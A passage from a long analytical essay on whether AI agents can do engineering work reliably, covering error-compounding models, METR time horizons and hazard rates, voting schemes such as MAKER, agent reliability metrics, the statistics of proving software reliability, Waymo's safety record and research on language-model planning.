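| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Assuming that errors are independent can therefore make predictions too pessimistic or too optimistic. When errors accumulate, a model does better on short tasks than LeCun's formula predicts, but its performance then drops more abruptly as tasks get longer. On very long tasks it again does slightly better than predicted, though it nearly always fails at that length.

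Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying numbers, using about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Their formula fitted nearly all the results, while the independent-error formula did not fit them well. Their formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, but it worked when the prompt prescribed one method. The fit does not prove their proposed mechanism, because a version in which the errors partly cancel fitted about as well.

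Two of their points count against LeCun's conclusion. They argue that writing one token at a time is an advantage in one respect, because choosing a definite token at each step corrects errors by discarding small deviations before they build up. They also raised accuracy by changing the prompt rather than the model. When prompted to label each digit with its place in the number, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt.

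Most text is less uniform than a string of digits, and the risk of error is less evenly spread. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose separate error rates for a small number k of key tokens, which depend on distant context or settle a fact, and for the rest, which local grammar and context make easy to predict:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

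Suppose that 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key and each have a 1% chance of being wrong, while the others have almost none. The answer is then correct about 61% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of being wrong, it would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Errors also cluster in this model, because the text that follows a wrong choice at a key token fits that choice, so the answer reads fluently but is wrong.

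Researchers, most of them independent, assembled this model from other people's results and did not fit it to data. The model reduces the problem only if k grows more slowly than n, which is doubtful for engineering. A pump with twice as many components requires more decisions about interfaces, tolerances and failure modes, as well as more documentation.

### Half-lives and falling hazard rates

METR measures the length of a task in human working time, which none of these formulas uses. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connected the two through survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given success so far.

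Let S(t) be the chance that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then dS/dt = −λS, which gives S(t) = exp(−λt). When t equals the 50% time horizon T, S is one half, so λ = ln 2 / T and

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · t/T)

The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

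Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to the predicted third. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the curve predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the figure mixed people of different ability.

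In January 2026 Gus Hamilton re-analysed the data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k that lets the hazard rate change:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/T)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task gets longer when k is below 1. Hamilton (2026) found k below 1 for every model and for people. Ord accepted in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that this probably overturned his earlier hypothesis. He put k at about 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard falls by about 24% each time the task length doubles.

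The next table shows what follows for a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last column describes an imaginary group of people with the same horizon.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Models (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Success at 32 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

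Correcting for a falling hazard raises a model's estimated chance of finishing very long tasks but shortens the tasks it can complete with high reliability. The correction gives a model a small but real chance of completing a month of work, and it cuts the 99% horizon to less than a minute.

The figures at the extremes are unreliable. Skilled people can obviously work for more than 0.6 seconds with 99% reliability, so the Weibull curve must be wrong somewhere in that region. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better, and Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, which in this example would be about 17 minutes instead of 50 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible a priori, but says the data do not settle the question. The value of k is also uncertain. The forum post *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* puts it at 0.6 to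 0.9 for the strongest models, based on Hamilton's results. At 0.9, the 99% horizon would be nearly nine minutes.

It is also unclear whether the hazard falls during any individual task, because the curve comes from comparing tasks of different lengths, not from following agents through a single task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours. At a length of four hours, 93% of the successes would be on the easier kind, and the average hazard rate would be about a quarter of its starting value, even though the rate for each kind stayed constant. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper. GPT-5's consistent results on most of METR's two-hour tasks also indicate that much of the variation lies between tasks. The falling hazard is therefore weak evidence that agents recover from their mistakes.

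According to Ord, newer models have improved by lowering the hazard rate at all task lengths, while k has hardly changed. If that continues, the 99% horizon will grow as fast as the 50% horizon but remain much shorter. The 99% horizon would need about ten doublings to grow from 50 seconds to 16 hours, which would take roughly three and a half years at four months each. With a constant hazard rate, it would need six doublings, or two years.

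### A million steps without an error

All of these curves describe an agent working alone on a task. Errors also occur constantly in computer memory and communication links, and engineers make these systems dependable by adding redundancy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to language models in a system called MAKER.

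Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and requested one move per call. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. No call included the long history that could have led to self-conditioning.

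For every move, the system collected answers until one was ahead of all others by k votes. (This k is a number of votes and has nothing to do with the Weibull k.) If each call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the lead moves up and down like a gambler's winnings, and the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). The chance of getting all s steps right is then

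P(all correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

For p = 0.99 and a million steps, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 36% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. With a single call per step, there would be almost no chance of a perfect run. Reaching a lead of four takes only about 4.1 calls per step on average. Increasing the required lead by one vote allows about 99 times as many steps at the same reliability, so the number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

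The real model made about one error per thousand calls, so the researchers chose a lead of three. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Voting works this well only if the steps are small. If a single call had to produce 100 moves, two answers would seldom match completely, and the researchers' formula gives a cost about 2.7 times as high at p = 0.99. With 1,000 moves per call, the cost would be about 23,000 times as high.

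Errors also have to be independent between calls. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two runs never failed on the same position. But over the full million, more positions had two wrong votes than chance would explain, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model was confused. The error rate rose from about 0.1% to about 10% when answers went past about 700 tokens.

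Voting helped much less when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running-total task with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. It improved the results only marginally, and written reasoning with the same number of tokens did far better. Voting probably helped so little because every vote came from the same model with the same flawed history in its input, so the errors were not independent.

### How much engineering work can use this

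MAKER needed someone to divide the task into steps beforehand, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to produce one. They have begun testing a version that also divides up the problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but they say it is unknown which tasks cannot be divided. They also concede that a short program solves the Towers of Hanoi. A short program can also do much of the engineering work that divides into a million identical steps, and once a model has written and tested that program, no further model calls are needed.

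The answers also have to be comparable. A program can compare the values that two calls produce when configuring a timer in the pump's firmware, and those values should be the same. But two designs for the pump's housing will never match, even if both are good, so no design can build up a lead in votes.

Finally, the right answer has to be more common than any wrong one. If it turns up only 40% of the time and the other answers all make the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by four will pick the right one 16% of the time. Suppose the requirement to hold the flow rate "within 5%" means 5% of the set rate, but the model usually reads it as 5% of the pump's maximum. More votes will make the wrong reading more likely to win. At low flow rates, that could make the dose dangerously wrong.

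Checks can help where answers cannot be compared. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a system that checks each step and retries any that fail. In their 100-step example, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and at most one in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the system completes the whole task correctly at least 95.6% of the time and makes fewer than 200 attempts on average.

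Making more attempts at a step does not make the accepted result more reliable, because its reliability depends on the model and the checker. If nothing repairs errors later, guaranteeing 95% success over 100 steps requires that at most about one accepted step in 1,950 be wrong. Over 1,000 steps the limit is one in 19,500, and few engineering checks are that good. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) notes that code can pass a fixed set of tests and still be wrong, but its theory does not cover such false passes or errors that several agents share.

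Their theory does show how linked checks can make up for missing answers. If one test covers several parts and passes, it shows that all of them work, but if it fails, it identifies the faulty part only when the others are already known to be sound. Engineers do something similar when they test the pump's sensor and motor separately before testing them together.

It would also help if the same few mistakes kept recurring, since engineers could then build a check for each. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens when the task, the tools and the standard for accepting the work stay fixed. It cites a finding that two error types account for 86% of failures on a set of short programming problems. One of the two is AssertionError, which usually means only that a test failed, so it may cover many different mistakes. The paper also accepts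 that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of difficult decisions grows with the length of the task.

In the pump project, this kind of error correction suits unit conversions, routine calculations, checking drawings against a parts list and much of the firmware. These jobs have small steps and results that a program can compare or test. Choosing the requirements and the overall design involves far fewer steps whose results can be compared by voting.

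## Reliability as engineers measure it

Checks and voting can raise an agent's success rate, but a manufacturer cannot certify a product on its average success rate. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. A success rate leaves out both the period and the conditions. It also gives every failure equal weight, so a misspelt label counts the same as a tenfold overdose.

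Safety standards set stricter limits for failures that could do more harm. In civil aviation, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this is less extreme than it sounds. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies for 30 years, a system that only just meets the target has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft carries many such systems. They also cite an air traffic control computer that is allowed only three seconds of downtime a year.

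The right unit for a reliability limit depends on whether the function runs continuously or only when needed. An infusion pump doses continuously, so the limit on wrong doses should be a rate per hour of use. Its air alarm only has to work when air enters the line, so the alarm's limit should be a probability of failure each time that happens.

These limits apply to the finished pump, no matter who or what designed it. An agent that writes the firmware can make many mistakes as long as somebody catches them before release, but an agent that adjusted the dose with nobody checking would have to meet the limits itself.

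### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their attempts at a set of engineering tasks. Agent A always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The table shows the average results if each agent tries every task five times.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once | 80% | 99.97% |
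| Tasks solved all five times | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent B's figures are 1 − 0.2^5, 0.8^5 and (2 × 0.8 − 1)². The last is its outcome consistency, defined as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Outcome consistency is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so it means little without the success rate.

Agent B is better if a program can pick out the one good attempt in five. Otherwise agent A is much easier to work with, because a company can find out which jobs agent A cannot do and give those to a person.

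### The Princeton reliability study

The most thorough attempt to measure these differences comes from a Princeton group that includes Narayanan. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the classical definition of reliability does not yet fit agents. It is unclear what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list the tasks an agent will meet, and its tools and data keep changing. The researchers instead looked for qualities that aviation, nuclear power, railways and other safety-critical industries all demand, and settled on four dimensions and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

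| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and tool calls |
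| Robustness | Faults | accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Environment | accuracy with reformatted data and tools ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
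| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity, counting only tasks with a violation |

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. They took 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. These questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used airline tasks from a second benchmark, τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

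Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the settings allowed it, the researchers turned off random token selection, so any remaining variation came from smaller causes, such as rounding that depends on how busy the servers are. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also made tool calls fail at random, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules.

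Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years. Overall reliability, measured as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because an agent browsing the web can fail in more ways than an agent with a fixed set of tools.

Calibration improved most clearly. Older models often gave high confidence to answers that turned out wrong, while the confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, is much closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and gives no help in deciding which results to check. Discrimination, the ability to separate good results from bad ones, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

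Outcome consistency stayed low for all 15 models. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. If they are right, making models bigger could lower consistency even as it raises accuracy.

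The models coped well with faults and changed formats, scoring close to 1. However, retries made the fault test milder than it looks. The researchers set the fault rate at 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so a lasting fault would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble and sharply lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA.

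Recent models also broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violations' frequency and average severity, so an agent that did something disastrous in one task out of 100 would score 0.99. Because the score can be high despite rare disasters, the group left safety out of the overall average.

The study used only one harness per benchmark, neither benchmark involves engineering, and a language model judged the violations. Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. For agent B, five runs would give an average outcome consistency of 0.49 instead of the true 0.36, because some tasks would succeed on all five runs by luck. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this metric, so figures that critics quote from it may be wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*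 (2026) also warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. None of these limits suggests that the low consistency scores are too pessimistic about the models tested, but the size of the improvement over time could well differ on other work.

An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, so one could object that reliability will follow as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that no current model is close to it on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger for narrow, routine jobs that models have nearly mastered, where higher accuracy does bring consistency. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each task has an outcome consistency of 0.96 and solves 95% of tasks on all five of five attempts.

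### What it costs to prove reliability

An agent may be reliable without anyone being able to show it. Suppose a manufacturer wants 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than one job in 10,000. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The manufacturer needs a run of successes so long that an agent at the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

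(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 jobs, engineers need to see it complete about 30,000 jobs without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of jobs needed is 3 divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 jobs. Computers can run the jobs in parallel, but someone has to judge the results. At 15 minutes each, checking 30,000 of them would take an engineer nearly four working years. By comparison, 26 τ-bench tasks with five runs each make 130 runs. Even if an agent succeeded in all of them, this would only show a failure rate below about 2.3%, and repeated attempts at the same task are weaker evidence than attempts at different tasks.

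This kind of testing is far too slow to confirm that a system meets aviation's target. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

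Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli applied it to an experimental program whose failure rate fell by about three-quarters, on average, with each bug removed. To reach the aviation target, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini treated the same problem as one of belief. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

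R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Engineers need other evidence to be more confident, such as a simple design, small changes to a product with a long record, or a mathematical proof.

Certification of safety-critical software relies heavily on such evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

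Language models are at a disadvantage here because an inspector cannot work out a design from billions of parameters. Developers also replace the models often. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and only another long period of testing can rule one out. A new version of a model changes far more than a bug fix does, so 30,000 successful trials with the old version do not show that the new one is reliable.

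This is a serious obstacle to letting an agent control the pump, but a smaller one to letting an agent design it, because inspectors can read and test firmware whether a person or a model wrote it. The agent's record alone doesn't justify skipping those checks. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, n successes out of n justify a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product will succeed. Twenty good firmware releases would give 21/22, or about 95%. The same calculation applies to a human engineer with 20 good releases, whose work manufacturers also check.

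### The march of nines

Karpathy gave the best-known account of how slowly reliability improves in an October 2025 interview with Patel, where he called the process a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine. Reaching 99% adds a second and 99.9% a third, and he said that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He estimated that his self-driving team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years.

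If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, the failure rate falls exponentially as work accumulates, which is not in itself an argument against scaling. METR's time horizons imply a similar decline. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, the failure rate on short tasks of fixed length falls tenfold every 13 months under a constant hazard rate, or every 22 months with the falling hazard rate that Hamilton found. Karpathy's rough figures give 20 to 30 months per nine at Tesla. At these rates, going from 90% to 99.99% reliability would take between three and eight years. Matching human engineers "within a few years" is therefore plausible for work that needs one or two more nines, but optimistic for work that needs four.

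Karpathy's rule is an impression from experience, and data from Littlewood and Strigini suggest it may be too optimistic. In tests of one command and control system, the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. If that pattern continued, each further nine would take about 80 times as much total testing. Testers first find the faults that cause frequent failures. The remaining faults take longer to find, and each matters less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

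Karpathy cites self-driving cars as a precedent. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, and Karpathy had a flawless ride in a Waymo prototype in about 2014. In the 2025 interview he said self-driving was still "nowhere near done", with few cars on the road and remote staff helping them, though he admitted he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

Deployment has grown a lot since then. By September 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, ran more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, Hubbard reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Waymo still accounts for a tiny share of traffic. It added 50 million driverless miles between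 the end of March and the end of June, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company calculates that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer serious ones. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also found fewer crashes over about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* puts Waymo's rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

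Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against old cars and distracted drivers, so it mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. The counts also leave out failures such as blocking traffic. Proving reliability takes a lot of driving here too. After 271 million miles, Waymo still does not have enough data to report on fatal crashes separately.

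Self-driving supports Karpathy's point about the delay, since more than a decade passed between a flawless demonstration and a service of this size. It also shows that a learning system can reach high reliability in a hard physical task, because one crash per 780,000 miles is nearly six nines per mile.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

A self-driving car has to act immediately, and a collision can't be undone. Most engineering mistakes do no harm until the product is in use, and before then a team can test the design, discard it and start again. Karpathy replies that production software is like driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. That is true of software that goes live without much checking, but less so of a pump, which has to pass verification and validation first.

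Patel raised two further differences. Self-driving teams spent years on basic perception and common sense, which language models now already have, and another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy doubted that models generalise as well as the first point assumes. He largely granted the second, saying that software is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. That supports the forecast for firmware, but not for moulding the housing.

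Engineering is harder to automate reliably than driving for other reasons too. Driving is one task, and Waymo's cars repeat it millions of times a week under measurement, so engineers can find and fix rare failures. A manufacturer may develop a new pump only once in several years. Engineering also consists of many different tasks, and reliability achieved in motor control does not carry over to choosing a plastic. Karpathy has since become more optimistic, but mainly about work whose results are easy to check.

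### Human error, redundancy and review

People are unreliable too, and a machine only has to do better than whoever does the job now. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that human surgeons fail frequently enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. Waymo's cars are far from meeting a standard of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, but they still appear to be safer than human drivers.

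The fair comparison for AI in engineering is with a team of engineers and its checks, which together catch many of the members' mistakes. Replacing several people with copies of one model could let more mistakes through, because the copies are likely to miss the same ones.

A related reply is that engineers have always built dependable systems from undependable parts. Voting between repeated answers is one example, and Butler and Finelli's calculation shows how much it depends on independent errors. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the chance of failure in any given hour could be as high as about 1%.

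Experiments with human programmers found that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had people write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who never communicate tend to go wrong in the same places. Using separate versions still improved reliability, but by much less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

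Different kinds of protection are less likely to fail together than several versions of the same kind. If the pump has a mechanical limit on its flow rate, a firmware bug cannot push the flow above that limit, whichever model wrote the code. With such protection, engineers can tolerate unreliable design work, provided that someone foresees the danger. The approach also has a good record in practice. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches, which ran complex software and reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

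Human review is enough protection for many uses. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely, even though they are not fully reliable, because a person approves their output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone.

Review limits how much labour the agent saves, and reviewing code is already a considerable burden. Poor discrimination matters most here, because if an agent's confidence separated its sound work from its faulty work, the pump's engineers could accept the routine parts and concentrate on the doubtful ones. On open-ended tasks like GAIA's, agents' confidence has not clearly become better at separating the two in two years, so the engineers would have to check everything that could hurt a patient, including the parts the agent rated as certain.

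## Making and revising long plans

An engineering team has to decide what to do and in what order. Suppose the pump's developers have three prototypes and a climate chamber that holds one pump at a time. A drop test can wreck a prototype, so the team has to finish a unit's flow tests before dropping it. Critics have long argued that language models cannot work out such an order by themselves, and until 2024 the test results clearly supported them.

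### What a planning problem is

Automated planning is a branch of AI much older than language models. Its researchers describe a problem by its states, its actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it adds and deletes. The goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. In a state s, an action a is possible only if all its preconditions are in s, and it then produces the state

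s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Here del(a) is the set of facts that the action makes false, and add(a) is the set it makes true. A plan is a sequence of possible actions that leads from the starting state to a state that contains the goal.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

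| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, and A is clear |
| Put C on the table | The hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| Put B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
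| Put A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B and B is on C |

The order matters because the two parts of the goal interfere with each other. Anyone who puts A on B first has to take A off again to put B on C. The drop test causes a similar problem because it breaks the prototype, and later tests need a working one.

A program can check a plan by stepping through it, confirming that each action's preconditions hold in the current state and updating the state after each action. It then compares the final state with the goal. Researchers usually write the problem in a formal language called PDDL and check plans with a program called VAL. Checking a plan takes little more work than reading it, but finding one can be very hard because the number of possible states grows quickly with the number of objects. Three blocks can be arranged on a table in 13 ways, and ten blocks in nearly 59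 million.

### The original objection

From 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used these tools to test language models. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *PlanBench* that most claims about planning came from common-sense tasks, where nobody can tell whether a model is planning or recalling a plan. They generated 600 Blocksworld problems, each with three to five blocks and solvable in at most 16 actions, and used software to check the answers.

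*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 34% of the planning problems it was given. When the researchers gave 50 people one problem each, 39 solved theirs. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved examples raised its score only to 20%.

The researchers then changed the names, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast", but kept the rules the same. The change makes no difference to a classical planner, which searches for plans using only the formal description. But GPT-4's success rate fell to 4%, and to 2% when random strings replaced the names. Valmeekam and his co-authors concluded that the model was mostly matching patterns it had seen in training.

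Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model cannot be reasoning its way to an immediate answer, because it spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. They also found that GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at producing them. On graph-colouring problems, having the model criticise its own solutions made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings that it had found by luck.

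### Pairing a model with a checker

Kambhampati and colleagues still see a role for language models in planning. In their proposal, LLM-Modulo, a model suggests plans and separate programs called critics test them. Hard critics check objective requirements, such as preconditions, deadlines and budgets. Soft critics, which may themselves be language models, assess matters such as style. If a hard critic rejects a plan, a controller turns the criticisms into a new prompt and the model generates another plan.

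The group had already tried a simple version with GPT-4 and VAL on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Within 15 rounds of feedback, the model solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems and 35 of 50 package-delivery problems. If the 50 Blocksworld failures were typical, feedback would raise GPT-4's overall success rate on Blocksworld from 34% to about 88%. With misleading names, the model solved only 5 of 50 problems after feedback, because it rarely suggested anything close to a working plan.

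LLM-Modulo guarantees that every plan it returns satisfies the hard critics, but not that it will find a plan. The guarantee also depends on how accurately and completely the problem is described. If a drop test can crack the pump's seals but the description omits this, the critics will approve a schedule that measures leaks after the drop, and the team may blame the design for damage the test caused. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model can help draft the description, with human experts correcting it. Much of the difficult engineering knowledge is added at that stage.

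In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that wrote out its reasoning before answering. Within a week or so, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, while the best ordinary model solved 62.6%. ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model.) When random names replaced the familiar ones, o1-preview still solved 37.3%. On longer problems, needing at least 20 actions, it solved only 23.6% even with familiar names.

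The reasoning model was also slower and more expensive than a classical planner. It took 40 seconds and about 42 cents per problem, while Fast Downward solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. The group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), described reasoning models as much better at generating plans, though the plans still needed external checks. That was already a considerable retreat from the claim that language models cannot plan.

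### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made a broader case against reasoning models. They compared pairs of similar models, one of which reasoned in writing, on puzzles whose size they could increase. One puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, and the others involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. On small puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit that written reasoning only postpones.

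The best-known reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author, Alex Lawsen, credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the tests had treated limits on output length as failures of reasoning. A Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens a move the answer would be longer than the models could write, so a model might know the method and still fail. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution, yet the scoring program counted every response to them as a failure.

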